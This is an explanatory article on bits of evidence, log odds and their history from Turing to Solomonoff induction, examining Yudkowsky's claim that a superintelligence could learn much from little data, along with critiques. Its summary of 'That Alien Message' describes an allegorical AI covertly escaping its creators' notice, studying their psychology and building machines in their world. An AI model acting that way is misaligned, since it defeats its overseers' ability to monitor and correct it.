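# Bits of evidence and log odds in arguments about how much an AI can learn

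## What is a bit of evidence?

A bit of evidence is a unit for the strength of an observation, and one bit doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. The unit is part of Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and has a fixed rule for revising them after new observations. Codebreakers and statisticians have used close relatives of it since the 1940s. More recently, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, and others have used it to argue that a sufficiently capable reasoner could learn far more from a little data than people do. The most famous version of the argument is Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008). Bits of evidence measure only how much the data bear on the question asked. How far the argument holds also depends on how much information the data contain and how much a real reasoner can extract.

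### From odds to log odds

A hypothesis here is a possible account of the world that is specific enough to imply probabilities for observations. The odds for a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4:1. The prior is the probability or odds that a reasoner gives the hypothesis before considering the evidence.

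Bayes' rule tells the reasoner how to revise the prior. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and P(E|H) for the probability of E if H is true. Then:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

The same equation holds for the negation of H. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is often hard to estimate. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

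P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

On the left stand the posterior odds, meaning the odds after the evidence. The first bracket holds the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and base 2 gives a result in bits:

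log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + log₂(likelihood ratio)

The log odds of a hypothesis are the logarithm of its odds. They are zero when the odds are even, positive when the hypothesis is more likely true than false, and negative when it is more likely false than true.

| Log odds in bits | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1:1,024 | 0.1% |
| −1 | 1:2 | 33% |
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% |
| +1 | 2:1 | 67% |
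| +2 | 4:1 | 80% |
| +5 | 32:1 | 97% |
| +10 | 1,024:1 | 99.9% |
| +20 | about 1,000,000:1 | 99.9999% |

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a 2016 guide on an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to found, gives a worked example. A traveller knows that either Andrew or Betty will come to the airport and thinks each equally likely, so the log odds for Betty start at 0. The couple own a blue car and a red one, and Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to take the blue one. Betty is four times as likely as Andrew to honk, and twice as likely to be there already when the traveller arrives. The traveller finds a blue car waiting, and it honks. The colour contributes −1 bit, the honk +2 and the early arrival +1. The total is 0 − 1 + 2 + 1 = +2 bits, or odds of 4:1, so the probability that Betty is driving is 80%.

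An observation worth two bits always moves the log odds by two, but how much it changes the probability depends heavily on the starting point. Lowering a probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million takes about 13.3 bits, while lowering it from 11% to 10% takes about 0.15, even though both are drops of roughly one percentage point. Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 have infinite log odds, so no finite amount of evidence can bring a reasoner to either one, and a reasoner who starts at one can never leave it.

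Strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis improbable, as in medical screening. Arbital's example uses figures from an uncited study of Chinese blood donors. About 1 donor in 100,000 had HIV, which puts the prior at about −16.6 bits. The screening test is positive for 99.7% of people with the virus and 0.2% of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.997/0.002, or about 500. That is almost 9 bits of evidence. Adding it to the prior gives about −7.6 bits, or roughly a 1 in 200 chance that a donor who tests positive has the virus. Equivalently, among ten million donors, about 100 have HIV and nearly all of them test positive, but so do about 20,000 of the others. Someone who seeks a test because of a particular worry starts from a higher prior, so the same 9 bits leave them with a higher probability of having the virus. Some hypotheses have priors much lower than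 −16.6 bits, as in Yudkowsky's lottery example.

### Bletchley Park and after

In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), written before the unit existed, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came close to defining the strength of evidence as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. He attached little importance to the idea because he viewed probability as the frequency of events and opposed the Bayesian view.

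Alan Turing arrived at the measure independently in 1940 or 1941, while working to break the German navy's Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979), by his statistical assistant, the mathematician I. J. Good, credits Turing as the first to see the value of naming the unit. With logarithms to base 10 he called it a ban, and a tenth of it a deciban, by analogy with the decibel. Evidence in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a factor of 10 is ten decibans and a factor of 2 is about three. One deciban is therefore about a third of a bit. The name came from the town of Banbury, where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed, and the procedure was called Banburismus.

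Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, explains what those scores measured. A naval Enigma held three wheels from a set of eight, in any of 336 orders, which was too many for the codebreakers' search machines to try. Banburismus could often identify the right-hand wheel, which cut the number to 42. To do this, the staff needed pairs of messages with stretches that the machine had enciphered at the same settings. They slid one message along the other and, at each offset, looked for places where the letters matched. Two letters match by chance about 1 time in 26 at a wrong offset, but about 1 time in 17 at a right one, because some letters are more common than others in ordinary language and the machine had transformed both messages in the same way.

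Those two rates determine the simplest version of the score. An agreement has a likelihood ratio of 26/17, so it adds about 1.8 decibans to the case for the offset, while a disagreement subtracts about 0.09. Turing worked to a tenth of a deciban. Good proposed counting in half-decibans and rounding to whole numbers, having calculated that this would lose little evidence. The change halved the time the work took.

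Turing also wrote an introduction to the method, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which remained secret until 2012. It has sections on "The Factor Principle" and "Decibanage". Good published the approach for statisticians in his book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) and made "weight of evidence" his usual term for the logarithm. Secrecy still applied, so the book credited Turing with borrowing the decibel from acoustics and did not mention Banbury. The physicist E. T. Jaynes taught the same quantity in lectures from 1955 to 1964, calling it "evidence". He later supposed, in *Comments*, that "deciban" had failed to catch on because nobody could see a reason for the name.

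Jaynes measured evidence in decibels, which are the same unit as decibans. He tried rewriting his treatment with natural logarithms but went back, because readers have a feel for powers of ten. He and Good both thought that a change of about one deciban was near the smallest that people can notice intuitively. Starting from even odds, one deciban raises a probability from 50% to about 56%. The word "bit" came from the statistician John Tukey, by way of Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Arbital uses bits in its airport example and powers of ten in its HIV test example, but the choice makes no substantive difference.

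### Three meanings of "bit"

The word "bit" now covers three quantities that are easy to confuse. On a disk, a bit is one binary digit of storage. In Shannon's theory, bits also measure the surprise of an outcome, which is −log₂ of its probability. Heads on a fair coin has one bit of surprise, and an outcome with a 1 in 1,024 chance has ten. Bits of evidence are log₂ of a likelihood ratio, so they are defined only for a specific pair of hypotheses.

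A one-megabyte file that records eight million tosses of a fair coin takes eight million bits to store. Any particular sequence of that length has a probability of 1 in 2 to the power of eight million, so its surprise is also eight million bits. Yet the file provides zero bits of evidence about whether Andrew or Betty is driving to the airport, because the sequence is equally probable either way. It may also provide little evidence about the coin itself. If the rival hypothesis is that the coin lands heads 50.01% of the time, all eight million tosses yield on average only about a quarter of a bit in favour of fairness, compared with well over 200,000 bits if the rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 60% of the time.

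An observation can also supply more bits of evidence than it takes to store. A positive HIV test takes one bit to store, as a yes or no, but supplies nine bits of evidence. The evidence an observation gives for one hypothesis over a rival equals its surprise under the rival minus its surprise under the favoured hypothesis. Because surprise is never negative, the evidence can't exceed the surprise under the rival. A healthy person has a 1 in 500 chance of testing positive, which makes a positive result nine bits of surprise. A person with HIV will almost certainly test positive, so the surprise to subtract is close to zero.

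Good objected to calling weight of evidence "information". In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, written for an American intelligence journal in 1965, he argued that the word wrongly suggested the concept came from Shannon's theory, which was developed later.

### How much evidence to expect

Before running a test, one can work out how much evidence it will give on average. The expected weight of evidence is the average number of bits an observation will give for a hypothesis H over its rival H′ if H is true:

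Σ P(e|H) × log₂ [P(e|H) / P(e|H′)]

The sum runs over every outcome e. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when every outcome has the same probability under both hypotheses, and positive otherwise. Good took this as a sign that the definition was sensible, because it means that looking at new evidence is never a mistake on average, leaving aside the effort and expense of looking.

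Turing calculated the expected weight to judge Banburismus before using it. At the single-letter rates, a correct offset produces an agreement one time in 17, which adds 1.8 decibans, and a disagreement the other sixteen times, which subtracts 0.09, so the average gain is about 0.02 decibans per letter. Enigma messages ran to 200 letters at most, so a full overlap would give about four decibans, or 1.4 bits, which is very little when dozens of offsets compete.

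The average also depends on which hypothesis is true. The HIV test gives an average of 8.9 bits for infection when the person has the virus, and 8.3 bits against it when the person does not. Individual results vary around these averages. Turing found that when the weight of evidence follows a bell curve, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its mean. A test with an expected weight of ten decibans, a little over three bits, will therefore favour the false hypothesis about one time in seven. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, called this result "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics", since it means that sound evidence will often mislead.

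### When bits add up

The airport sum assumes, as Arbital mentions in passing, that the three observations are independent. More precisely, they must be independent given each hypothesis. If Betty is the driver, learning the colour of the car must not change the probability of a honk, and the same must hold if Andrew is the driver. In general, the weight of two pieces of evidence together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second *given the first*. When the observations are independent under both hypotheses, the first doesn't change the weight of the second, so you can add the bits from each.

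If the donor with the positive HIV result tests positive again, and the errors of the two tests are independent, the second result adds another 9 bits. The total rises from −7.6 to about +1.3, which makes the probability of infection about 71%. But a false positive may have a lasting cause, such as an antibody that reacts with the test every time. Suppose half of all false positives arise this way and the rest come from random laboratory errors. A healthy donor who has tested positive once then has about a 50% chance of testing positive again, compared with 99.7% for an infected donor. The likelihood ratio of the second result is therefore about 2, so it adds one bit instead of the 9 it would add if the errors were independent, and the odds of infection are only about 1:100. If every false positive had a lasting cause, the second test would add almost nothing.

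Evidence that a juror has already counted has zero weight the second time. Good used this as the limiting case, arguing that a juror should not hold police suspicion against the accused because the evidence behind it will come up again in the trial.

Dependence can also make evidence stronger than the simple sum. In Banburismus, if letters matched independently, three matches in a row would occur at a correct offset about 1 time in 4,913. Such runs are more frequent in real language because it repeats whole words and fragments of words. Turing scored runs of letters as units, which worked in messages too short for single-letter scoring.

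Two observations are independent for a reasoner if learning one would not change the reasoner's probability for the other. Physically separate things can fail this test. In Jaynes's example, the apple crop and the peach crop don't affect each other, but news of a bad year for apples changes what a sensible person expects of the peaches.

### A hypothesis that comes back to life

Even a correct sum of bits compares only the hypotheses that someone has listed. Jaynes made this point with a factory example in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft of chapter 4 of his book *Probability Theory*. Eleven machines make small parts. Ten turn out one bad part in six, and the eleventh turns out one in three. An inspector picks a box without knowing which machine filled it. The odds that it came from the worse machine are 1:10, or −10 decibels. Each bad part is twice as probable if the box came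 from the worse machine, so it adds 3 decibels (one bit). Each good part subtracts 0.97, which Jaynes rounds to 1. After twelve parts, five of them bad, the total is −10 + 15 − 7 = −2 decibels, or a probability of about 40% that the box came from the worse machine.

Now suppose that the inspector tests fifty parts and all fifty are bad. The total is +140 decibels, or odds of a hundred trillion to one that the box came from the machine that makes one bad part in three. No sensible person would believe this, because that machine would almost never produce fifty bad parts in a row. The odds are so high only because the other ten machines are even less likely to do so.

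In the section of the book called *Multiple hypothesis testing*, Jaynes repairs the calculation by adding a third hypothesis, that something has gone badly wrong and 99% of the parts are defective. He gives it a prior of one in a million, or −60 decibels. For the first few bad parts, the evidence for the one-in-three machine still rises by 3 decibels a part, while the evidence for the third hypothesis rises by nearly 8. The evidence for the one-in-three machine peaks at +10 decibels after seven bad parts. It then falls because the third hypothesis has become the main alternative, and each further bad part favors that hypothesis over the one-in-three machine by 4.7 decibels. After eleven bad parts in a row, the third hypothesis is more likely than not. After fifty, the evidence for the one-in-three machine, which had seemed certain before, is at about −187 decibels.

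The original count was arithmetically correct. Fifty bad parts favour the one-in-three machine over the one-in-six machines by 150 decibels, with or without a third candidate. But adding a third hypothesis changes what it means for one of them to be false. The negation of a hypothesis was previously its single rival, and is now a mixture of two rivals whose proportions shift as the evidence comes in. The bits for a hypothesis against everything else therefore no longer add in a fixed way, though the bits between any two hypotheses still do. Jaynes's rule of thumb is that when the hypotheses are at least ten decibels apart, each is in effect tested against its most plausible rival at the time.

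The third hypothesis could rise from one in a million because its prior probability was above zero. If Jaynes had left it off the list, no run of bad parts could have raised its probability. One attraction of Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method, is that it starts with every computable hypothesis on the list.

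## How does the measure lead to the claim that little data is enough?

Yudkowsky developed the argument in five texts published between 2007 and 2022. All five use the same calculation, in which a hypothesis starts with some number of bits against it and the evidence has to supply enough bits to offset them. In the early texts he stresses how much evidence a belief needs, and in the later ones how much evidence a small amount of data could supply.

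### The lottery

In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a lottery in which players try to match six balls out of seventy. There are 131,115,985 combinations, so the log odds that any one of them will win are about −27 bits. He imagines a black box that always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time, so a beep gives two bits of evidence. About 32.8 million losing combinations would pass one box, and about 8.2 million would pass two independent boxes. A combination that passes fourteen boxes has 28 bits of evidence in its favor, which brings its odds of winning to about 2:1. Passing seventeen boxes gives 34 bits and raises the probability above 99%.

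A player with ten boxes who stops at the first combination that sets off all ten has less than a 1% chance of winning. A losing combination sets off all ten less than once in a million tries, but there are so many combinations that about 125 losing ones would do it. Most of the evidence is needed to reach even odds, which takes 27 bits, and getting from there to 99% takes only seven more.

Mark Xu (2021) argues in *Strong Evidence is Common* that evidence this strong is common in everyday life. Before he tells a stranger his name, the stranger's odds that he is called Mark Xu are at best 1 to a million. Afterwards, he guesses, the stranger would happily bet at 20:1 that Xu's driving licence says "Mark Xu". Hearing those two words therefore provided a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence.

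Commenters on Xu's post replied that further certainty is much harder to get. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, inspecting the licence can't raise the probability above 99.9%. Deception plays the same role as the third hypothesis in Jaynes's factory. A name is also informative because the speaker knows it and wants to pass it on, whereas nobody designed a falling apple to teach physics. Xu's example therefore shows that a few symbols can supply many bits on a question, but not that any particular set of symbols will do so.

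### Finding a theory and believing it

In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky applies the same arithmetic to science. Einstein reportedly said he would feel sorry for God if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted general relativity, his theory of gravity, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this confidence. Picking out the right hypothesis from 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, and a test that supplies only 20 bits would leave about a hundred candidates. The same limit applies to hunches and explicit reasoning. So when Einstein first thought of the right equations, he must already have had enough evidence to single them out.

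Yudkowsky then supposes, purely for illustration, that general relativity takes 29.3 bits to pick out. With 29.5 bits of evidence, Einstein would have thought the theory only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But it would be an odd coincidence if he had just that much evidence and no more. Going from even odds to 99% takes only 6.6 more bits, however many theories there are to choose from. And since people use evidence inefficiently, a person who finds the right theory probably has far more evidence than an ideal reasoner would need.

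This assumes that finding a theory means making it more probable than all its rivals combined. A theorist may instead use the evidence to narrow the options to a shortlist. With 19.3 bits of evidence for a 29.3-bit theory, about a thousand candidates remain, and someone who works through them will come across the right one well before having good reason to believe it.

Readers of the essay also objected that most theorists believe in their own theories and most are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Yudkowsky answers in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that there are too many possible theories for Einstein to have found the right one by pure chance, and that Einstein succeeded several times in a row. Yudkowsky concedes that the people remembered in history tend to be those who reached the answer first, on the least evidence, and he warns readers to keep in mind the many failures of armchair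 reasoning.

Bits help to settle how much luck can explain. If a thousand theorists guess independently, the chance that one of them is right is at most a thousand times the chance for any one of them, so luck accounts for at most ten bits. A blind guess at a 29.3-bit theory would need about 19 more bits. But luck can easily make up a smaller gap. If a hundred theorists each have a theory that their evidence makes 1% probable, on average one of them will be right, with no better grounds for certainty than the other ninety-nine. Einstein must therefore have had a great deal of evidence, but not necessarily enough to be sure.

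### What Einstein had to go on

In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that most of this evidence came from the form of other physical laws. In special relativity, Einstein had done away with absolute speed because nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving. He then tried to do the same for acceleration. An object's resistance to acceleration is always proportional to the pull of gravity on it, which suggested to him that gravity was a form of inertia. The new theory also had to agree with special relativity and conserve energy and momentum. Einstein looked for the simplest theory that met these conditions. In Bayesian terms, his hypotheses were about what physical laws are like in general, and his data were the laws already known. Someone who counted only measurements of gravity would think he had found the right equations with almost no evidence.

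The physicist Lee Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, supports part of this account. Several of Einstein's contemporaries tried to fit gravity into special relativity, and Smolin writes that this simpler approach agreed with all the data until 1919. Their approach treated the match between inertia and gravity as a coincidence, whereas Einstein's theory made it necessary. So Einstein did learn more from a known fact than his rivals did.

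However, Smolin rejects the idea that Einstein was a lone genius who followed mathematical beauty, a story that Einstein himself spread. Einstein depended on his friend Marcel Grossmann to teach him the mathematics, and his notebooks are full of approximations and simple examples. He later spent about 35 years looking for a unified theory, guided by elegance rather than a new physical principle, and failed. This failure weakens Yudkowsky's point about several successes in a row, but it fits his rule that nobody can find the right theory without evidence to pick it out.

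Yudkowsky adds that, as far as he knows, Einstein used the orbit of Mercury only at the end, as a check. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slightly with each orbit, and Newton's theory left 45 arcseconds of this movement per century unexplained, give or take 5. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) But Einstein had been interested in the problem since at least 1907, according to the editors of his papers in *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury* (1995).

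Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe how Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the movement in June 1913 from an early version of the theory, known as the *Entwurf* ("draft") theory. They first got 1,821 arcseconds, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and its mass enters the formula squared. Without the error, the theory gave 18. Einstein kept the theory for two more years. In November 1915 he listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for giving it up, and he used the 1913 calculation to show that his new theory gave 43.

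Einstein spent more than two years on a wrong theory, and its failure to match a measurement helped change his mind. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that Einstein completed the whole chain of reasoning without needing evidence to correct a mistake.

Even so, Mercury can't have supplied most of the bits. If the uncertainty of 5 arcseconds is a standard deviation, the measurement favours general relativity by only about three bits over a rival that allows any value from 0 to 100 equally. It favours general relativity over the draft theory by about 21 bits, but only if nothing else could explain the shortfall. Einstein and Besso looked for other effects, such as the Sun's rotation, and found none that could explain it. Janssen and Renn still think Einstein was rational to keep the draft theory, since a partial explanation was disappointing but didn't refute it.

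### The alien message

*That Alien Message* (2008) is about what better reasoners than Einstein could do. Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. One day, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second as seen from Earth. People treat each change as a bit. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits are very similar, and the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, so they arrange the groups in rows of 512. The first grid has 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits, and takes about a month and a half to arrive. Another follows every ten years.

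| Grid | What people infer |
|---|---|
| First | Two theories lead: the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton (cells that change by a fixed rule) |
| Second | The first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and none of the leading automaton theories; physicists propose laws of motion |
| Third | Information about acceleration forces a major revision of those laws |
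| Fourth | Changes in acceleration don't seem to matter |
| Fifth to seventh | The grids look almost exactly as expected |

People show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit the data they were built on. All seven grids total only 3.7 megabytes of data, but a whole civilisation spends decades studying them.

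The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens who send the message stand for its creators. The aliens are slower and less intelligent, and the humans' universe is probably a simulation on one of the aliens' computers. Over half a billion years of their own time, which is three days for the aliens, the humans learn the aliens' psychology, get onto their internet and begin building machines in their world, without the aliens ever suspecting anything.

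Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein did not come close to using his data efficiently. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam would have invented general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. Measuring acceleration takes at least three frames, because one gives positions, two give a velocity, and three show whether the velocity is changing. The third grid in the story plays the same role.

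### How much one observation can rule out

Yudkowsky agrees with those who say that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce. In *That Alien Message* he states the limit: one more bit "cannot be expected to" eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. The proof is short. Suppose that every hypothesis predicts the answer to a yes/no question with certainty, and that the hypotheses predicting "yes" have a total probability of p. With probability p the answer is yes, which eliminates the rest, a share of 1 − p. With probability 1 − p the answer is no, which eliminates a share of p. The expected share eliminated is therefore:

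p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is greatest when p is one half, and then it equals one half.

A single surprising answer can eliminate much more. If p is 1 in 1,024, the average share eliminated is only about 0.2%, but a "yes" eliminates 99.9%. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be catastrophic, Yudkowsky leaves out the word "expected" and writes that each bit "can eliminate at most half the probability mass". This is true for one bit of surprise, which eliminates exactly half, but not for every yes/no observation.

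At the maximum average rate, about 30 yes/no observations are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a billion. A reasoner who eliminated a quarter of the hypotheses with each observation would need 72, and one who eliminated 1% would need about 2,060. The first grid alone has more than four million bits, so within this limit people could find even a theory that took many thousands of bits to state. Yudkowsky argues that a limit can still be enormous, and compares it to a supernova, whose power output is finite but far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

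He adds two conditions. A redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity unless the two are correlated across the worlds the reasoner considers probable. Both conditions matter for the video of the apple, because successive frames are mostly alike and much of the remaining information is about the apple's skin, the background and the light. Like the file of coin tosses, a large video file may hold very little evidence on the question asked, in this case about gravity.

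### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect efficiency is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain how it works in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Every hypothesis is a computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of observations. Its complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces those probabilities, and its prior is 2^−K. Each extra bit of length halves the prior, so a 1,000-bit hypothesis starts with log odds of about −1,000 bits. The reasoner updates all the hypotheses by Bayes' rule and predicts the next observation from the weighted average of their predictions.

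No computer can do this exactly, because the list of programs is infinite. A program can approach the answer from below but can't compute how close it is. Complexity also depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by no more than the length of a translator between them.

Solomonoff induction makes a limited number of errors. In the simplest case, a 1,000-bit program with no randomness produces a sequence of yes-or-no observations. Each time Solomonoff induction favours the wrong answer, the observation rules out programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never ruled out, so the total weight can't fall below 2^−1,000. Solomonoff induction can therefore make at most 1,000 errors, however long the sequence.

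For processes that involve chance, Rathmanner and Hutter give a more general bound:

Σ E[hₜ] ≤ K ln 2

The term hₜ measures how far the reasoner's probabilities for observation t are from the true ones. To calculate it, take the difference between the square roots of the two probabilities for each possible outcome, square it, and add up the results. E is the average over what the true process might produce, and K is the complexity of that process. The expected total of hₜ over an unlimited number of observations is therefore at most about 0.69 times K. Solomonoff published the first such bound 14 years after the theory. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter, 1999) calls it the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

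The bound covers only errors in predicting the observed sequence. If two theories predict almost the same video, the reasoner can predict it almost perfectly without ever learning which theory is true. The errors can also come at any time, for example when a law first makes a visible difference late in the video. K is the complexity of the whole process behind the video, including the scene and the camera. If K is larger than the number of bits in three frames, the bound guarantees nothing about those frames.

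### What the apple claim asserts

Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence watching the apple would have general relativity among the hypotheses it was considering. He doesn't say that it would judge the theory probable, and he allows that it might still think Newtonian mechanics more likely. He also doesn't say that it would know the theory well enough to use it. Predicting Mercury's orbit, for example, would require the strength of gravity and the mass of the Sun as well. One commenter on the story nevertheless took him to mean that general relativity should be the most probable hypothesis after a few images, and planned to test this on any AI he built.

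These claims need very different amounts of evidence. Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so it needs no evidence to consider one. A reasoner with limited time has to come up with the theory, and doing so may depend more on mathematics than on data. Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann invented his curved geometries before Einstein used them, and argues that mathematicians who had never seen anything accelerate would still have invented calculus. To make general relativity probable, however, the video would have to favour it over Newton's theory. The two theories predict almost exactly the same fall, so the video would barely change the odds between them.

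It still helps to be considering the right theory already. If it is one of ten equally likely candidates, about three bits of evidence bring it to even odds. In the story, people spend ten years developing theories of the first grid, so the first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to decide between the two leading theories.

### From the story to AI risk

Yudkowsky uses the limit in the first item of *AGI Ruin*. His example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He infers that AI isn't limited to human ability or human learning speed. He argues that systems much smarter than people could learn from less evidence than people need, and that the theoretical limits on how much they could learn from it seem very high. He concludes that people can't count on having time to react. *Won't AIs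 be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that existing data may sometimes be enough for a sufficiently smart reasoner, and uses general relativity as its case study.

AlphaZero is better evidence for fast learning than for learning from little data. It used no human games, but it played millions of its own, and the rules of Go gave it the exact result of every move. An AI studying physics would need an accurate simulation to generate data as easily, and it would already have to know much of the physics to build one.

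## What can a few frames of video not reveal?

AlphaZero could play more games when it needed more data, but a reasoner with only three frames of a falling apple is limited to what those frames contain and what it can work out from them. The most detailed critique of the apple claim came in 2023 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Titotal interprets the claim as saying that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. Yudkowsky claimed less than this. Titotal accepts that an AI might write down the equations while exploring mathematics, but points out that a monkey at a typewriter could do so too, and asks whether the AI would learn anything it could use. The strength of the objections below therefore depends on whether the reasoner is supposed to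 consider general relativity, believe it or use it.

### What a falling apple shows

An AI would learn a great deal from the first few images, as titotal grants. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its middle move further than those near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the other. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows that movement can speed up. After that, the amount each new frame adds falls quickly. If each frame gives an equally good, independent measurement of the apple's acceleration, the uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of measurements. The 21st measurement therefore reduces it by 2.4%, and the 2,001st by 0.025%. More pixels may not help either, since a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on records little more than a toy one.

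Yudkowsky's story allows for this, since the later grids tell people almost nothing new. The real disagreement is about what the early frames reveal about gravity. Newton's law says that every mass attracts every other, but a video of two apples falling side by side shows no sign of it. The critique's figures for their motion are about ten times too small. Two apples of 0.1 kg each, with their centres 0.5 m apart, attract each other with a force of:

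F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Each apple therefore accelerates towards the other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. If nothing else disturbs it, it moves about 1.3 nanometres in 10 seconds, or roughly a millionth of a millimetre.

As an illustration, suppose that a camera locates an apple with a standard error of 1 mm and that the errors follow a bell curve. If two hypotheses predict positions a distance d apart, and σ is the standard error, the expected weight of evidence from one measurement is:

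d² / (2σ² ln 2) = (1.33 × 10⁻⁹)² / (2 × (10⁻³)² × 0.693) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹² bits

Getting one bit of evidence in favour of attraction would take nearly a trillion independent measurements over ten seconds. Three frames at thirty frames a second span only a fifteenth of a second. The evidence grows with the fourth power of time, so each measurement over that shorter span gives about 500 million times less.

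A trillion measurements would help only if the errors averaged out, and errors from air currents don't. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the gravitational pull between the two apples. Two apples side by side may also deflect the air so that it always pushes them slightly together, and more video would only make this false attraction look more certain.

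The critique goes too far, however, in calling the two apples evidence against Newton. His law also predicts no visible attraction between them, so seeing none barely changes the odds.

The stronger point is that many other explanations fit the same video. The camera might be in a spaceship that accelerates steadily, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner has to suppose that something outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts heavily against this. But Solomonoff induction measures simplicity by length of description, and even a huge number can have a very short description. Commenters added that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because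 an influence that spreads in all directions weakens with the square of the distance. Still, the Earth's pull grows by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall. That change is too small to detect in webcam video, and a constant pull is simpler to describe.

The spaceship example partly works against the critique, because Einstein began from much the same similarity between acceleration and gravity. The video could therefore prompt a reasoner to consider the idea behind general relativity, but it would give the reasoner no way to test the theory. This does not refute Yudkowsky's literal claim, but it rules out the stronger claims that the reasoner would come to believe the theory or could use it to predict anything new.

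### Is Einstein's theory simpler than Newton's?

If the data can't separate two theories, only the prior can favor one over the other. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by about one part in a billion. The reasoner also has to estimate the strength of gravity from the same video, and a tiny adjustment to that estimate would hide most of the difference. titotal concludes that there is no reason to consider general relativity when simpler physics explains everything in the video.

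One commenter replied that this takes Newton's theory as the default without arguing for it. Both theories predict the fall, so the fall favours neither. Einstein's equations also fit on one line:

Rμν − ½Rgμν + Λgμν = κTμν

The left side of Einstein's field equation describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in them. The commenter suspected that Newton's theory seems simpler partly because flat space is so familiar that people forget to count its definition as part of the theory. General relativity also follows from deeper physics. In quantum field theory, which treats particles as disturbances in fields, a force carried by a massless "spin-2" particle has to look like general relativity when gravity is weak.

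This exchange ended closer to agreement than it began. The critic objected that the one-line form of general relativity becomes much messier once its terms are expanded, but conceded that the theory could count as simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew about electricity, magnetism and light. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames. Deeper physics can make general relativity the natural choice, but a reasoner would have to learn that physics from something other than the frames.

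titotal also asked which law a programmer would choose for a simulation of a falling apple. The answer is neither, because a constant downward acceleration gives the same picture with less code. Both images in the essay were in fact computer graphics, made without either theory of gravity. An AI that can't rule out living in a simulation has to take such programs seriously. Some commenters replied that apples, cameras and the people who build AI could only arise in a universe with much richer physics, even if the picture itself is a fake. That reply may favour rich physics in general, but it doesn't single out general relativity.

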